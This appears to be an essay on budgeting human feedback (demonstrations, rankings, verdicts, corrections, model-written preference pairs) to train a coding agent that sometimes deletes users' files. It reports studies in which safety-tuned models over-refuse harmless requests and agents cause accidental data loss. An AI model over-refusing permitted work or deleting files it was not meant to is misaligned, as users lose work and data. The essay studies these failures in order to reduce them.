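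Splitting $13,000 between the two sources was generally no better than spending it all on one. However, the researchers didn't aim the human pairs at the model's weak points, and such targeting is what made a small number of human labels so useful in the *RLTHF* experiments.

Human data can also be bad. When Banerjee and colleagues used preferences inferred from Reddit votes, all three models scored lower than they had before training. Permission clicks from hurried users may be similarly unreliable.

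None of these experiments measured whether a model avoided harm, so they are better evidence about how quickly each source stops helping than about how much to spend on preventing deletions.

### One demonstration, then rankings

Evidence from robotics also supports starting with demonstrations, and one may be enough. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) simulated people teaching a car to drive, a lander to land and a robot arm to reach a target. After one demonstration, ten rankings taught the robot as much as rankings alone did with 30 for the car, 35 for the lander and 20 for the arm.

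Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a demonstration costs relative to a ranking. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) assumes that a preference query costs 20 units and that teaching a robot a skill costs 50, 100 or 200, depending on the teacher's experience. A demonstration would then cost the same as 2.5 to 10 rankings. The first demonstration would save much more than it costs with the car and the lander, but only about as much as it costs when a novice teaches the arm.

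Three demonstrations helped more than one with the lander and, early on, with the car, but they slowed learning with the arm, where good demonstrations were harder to give. Bıyık and colleagues prove that demonstrations should come before rankings, because the robot can then ask about whatever the demonstrations left unclear, though in simulation reversing the order made learning only slightly worse.

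Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person tried two methods: giving five demonstrations with a keyboard, and giving one demonstration plus 15 rankings. The researchers chose these numbers because simulated teachers did about equally well with both. Participants thought the robot did the task better after the rankings, and they preferred that method for future use (p < 0.05 for both). They didn't rate it as easier (p = 0.297), and several complained that the program took about 45 seconds to prepare each question. Each person therefore waited about 11 minutes in total, which isn't included if the budget is measured only in answers.

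In many cases, robots that learned only from demonstrations didn't reach for the target, so they avoided the harm but didn't do the job. Some of these robots had learned too strong an aversion to the block, which was closer to them in one of the tests than in training.

### How few safe answers are enough, and how many are too many

Language models can fail in the same way after training on too many refusals. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, took 20,000 general training examples and added between 100 and 2,000 demonstrations of safe answers to harmful requests. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers and the researchers reviewed them. Adding 500 to 1,000 was enough to make the models much less harmful. With 2,000, the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded harmful, such as how to kill weeds.

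Models trained on harmful questions were more likely to comply when a harmful request came as an instruction. Demonstrations for a coding agent should therefore start from requests worded the way users word them.

More recent experiments needed even fewer examples. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that 700 carefully selected examples made models about as safe as the full set of 40,000. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a model on only ten examples. Its share of safe answers rose from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset they came from. But on a test of harmless requests that look harmful, the share it answered fell from 100% to between 30% and 52%.

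A model can refuse too many harmless requests and still miss harmful ones. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two kinds of safety training raised refusals of harmless requests from 1.6% to 36% and 41%. Both trained models were fully reliable when the harmful request was explicit, but less reliable when they had to piece it together from scattered fragments. A coding agent might similarly refuse commands containing the word "delete" and still lose data through a series of ordinary-looking commands.

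Harmless examples reduce this problem. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three training sets of 2,400 examples each.

| Training examples | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Only harmful requests, with safe answers | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Only harmless requests that look harmful, with helpful answers | 27.4% | 18.1% |
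| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

The mixed set also gave a better overall balance than an existing set of 262,000 examples, though the model still refused more than a quarter of the harmless test requests.

Safety examples can also damage a model's other abilities. When Xie and colleagues trained their model on 1,000 short refusals, its average score on reasoning tests fell from 58% to 19%. When the model first rewrote the examples in its own words, it scored 49% and was nearly as safe. Rewriting takes no human time, so it is worth trying whenever someone else has written the demonstrations.

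So few examples may not be enough to prevent accidental deletions. Xie and colleagues argue that models already recognise harmful requests, and that the examples mainly activate this knowledge. But an agent that wipes a home directory by mistake is carrying out an ordinary request and has failed to foresee what its command will do. Ten refusals are unlikely to teach it to predict the effects of its commands. For each accidental deletion the developer finds, it makes sense to add a session in which deleting was right, such as one where the agent clears its own temporary files.

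### 200 hours for the file-deleting agent

Suppose a coding agent deletes files its user wanted in one of every 5,000 runs, and the developer can pay for 200 hours of reviewers' time. The figures below are assumptions, chosen to be close to published measurements where those exist.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Reviewers' pay | $40 an hour |
| Reading one run | 120 seconds |
| Giving a verdict, or picking the better of two runs | 5 seconds |
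| Correcting a harmful run | 60 seconds more |
| Deletions that reviewers overlook | 30% |
| Runs with a deletion, among those a search program picks | 1 in 250 |
| Writing and revising a policy | 40 hours |
| Preference pairs that a model writes from the policy | 10,000, at 2 cents each |
| Checking a sample of 400 pairs | 120 seconds per pair |
| Pairs that are correct | 90% |
| Correct pairs that differ enough to teach something new | 1 in 50 |

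For the first three plans in the next table, a useful lesson is a deletion that a reviewer catches, and for the policy it is a pair that is correct and new.

| Plan | What the time buys | Useful lessons | Cost per lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank random runs in pairs | 2,939 pairs | 0.8 | $9,700 |
| Approve or reject runs picked by search | 5,760 runs | 16 | $500 |
| Correct the deletions found by the same search | 5,752 runs | 16 | $500 |
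| Write a policy and check a sample of the model's pairs | 10,000 pairs, in 53 hours | 180 | $13 |

For verdicts, the reviewer's search time in the formula is zero because the program does the searching. Each run takes the reviewer 125 seconds, which costs $1.39. One run in 250 contains a deletion and reviewers catch 70% of those, so 0.28% of verdicts are useful. Dividing $1.39 by 0.0028 gives a cost of about $500 per useful verdict.

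Ranking random runs is a poor plan because reviewers would read 5,878 runs with a 31% chance that none contained a deletion. The problem is the random selection, since verdicts on random runs would also catch only 0.8 deletions on average, while rankings of runs picked by search would catch about 16. If the search program stopped working, verdicts would lose their whole advantage over rankings.

Corrections take almost the same total time as verdicts because reviewers need the extra minute for only 16 runs. They also teach the agent which of perhaps fifty commands was wrong and what to do instead. Verdicts would be the better use of reviewers' time if harm were common and each item short. If reviewers saw single commands that took five seconds to read, and half of them were harmful, they would catch a harmful command every 29 seconds with verdicts and every 89 seconds with corrections. A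 correction would then have to teach as much as three verdicts to justify the extra time.

The policy looks by far the cheapest, but only if it covers the agent's real mistakes. A model given "Ask before deleting files" can easily write pairs about agents that delete things on purpose. The GPT-5.6 deletions were usually accidents, so all 10,000 pairs could miss them. If fewer than five pairs taught the agent anything about its real deletions, corrections would be cheaper. The developer should therefore study a few real cases before writing the policy, using user complaints if the search hasn't found any.

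On recorded runs, a model applying the policy would still flag far more harmless runs than deletions, but it can help choose what reviewers read. The policy and the sample take 53 of the 200 hours, leaving 147. If we also assume that the model catches 75% of deletions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, one flagged run in 68 contains a deletion. Reviewers could then correct about 43 deletions in the remaining time, nearly three times as many as if they had spent all 200 hours on the original search. The developer would need about 415,000 recorded runs to find that many. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of harmless runs, only one flagged run in 334 would contain a deletion, and the original search would be better.

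Staging situations where the agent is likely to delete files would help even more. If one staged run in 20 ended in an unwanted deletion, reviewers could correct nearly 200 in the 200 hours. Those corrections would be less useful if the staged deletions had different causes from the real ones.

### Signs that the feedback isn't working

The developer can check the plan after each batch of labels by training the agent once on half of them and once on all of them, then testing both versions in situations that have led to deletions before. If doubling the labels makes no difference, more labels of the same kind probably won't help. Liu and colleagues saw performance stay flat when they added 12 million uncurated preference pairs.

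A bad start doesn't always mean failure, though. In one summarisation test by Banerjee and colleagues, a model's win rate fell from 41% to 20% after 230 human pairs and took about 6,000 pairs to recover. A developer with only a few dozen examples is safer trying another kind of feedback on the same sessions than concluding that the sessions are useless.

Bıyık and colleagues offer a stricter stopping rule for a robot that chooses its own questions. Before each question, the robot estimates how much information the answer would provide and subtracts a penalty for asking. It stops when even the best remaining question scores below zero. The developer still has to decide how much information justifies a minute of someone's time.

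Some warning signs, such as answers that break off in mid-sentence, take no human time to check. In one helpfulness test by Banerjee and colleagues, when spending on model-written pairs rose to $1,000, a model's win rate fell from 88% to 79% and its share of unfinished answers rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. A sharp rise in unfinished answers is a reason to run a full test, but a steady rate doesn't prove that further training is safe.

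To detect rising refusals, the developer should test the agent after every round of training on the same set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For the coding agent, the set could include requests to clear a cache or remove a build folder. If the agent starts asking permission for these, the developer should spend the next hours of the budget on harmless examples.

With rankings, the warning sign is that people can't tell the options apart. In the driving and throwing tasks that Bıyık and colleagues tested, this happened more often when the program chose questions without considering how hard they were to answer. An "about equal" button lets annotators report the problem. If they press it for most pairs, the developer needs pairs that differ more or another kind of feedback.

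When reviewers approve nearly everything, the agent may be safe or the reviewers may have stopped reading, and planted deletions can show which. If reviewers normally overlook 30% of deletions, an attentive reviewer has less than a 3% chance of approving three planted ones in a row. A reviewer who approves all three probably needs a break or a different task, and someone else should recheck the runs they approved that day.
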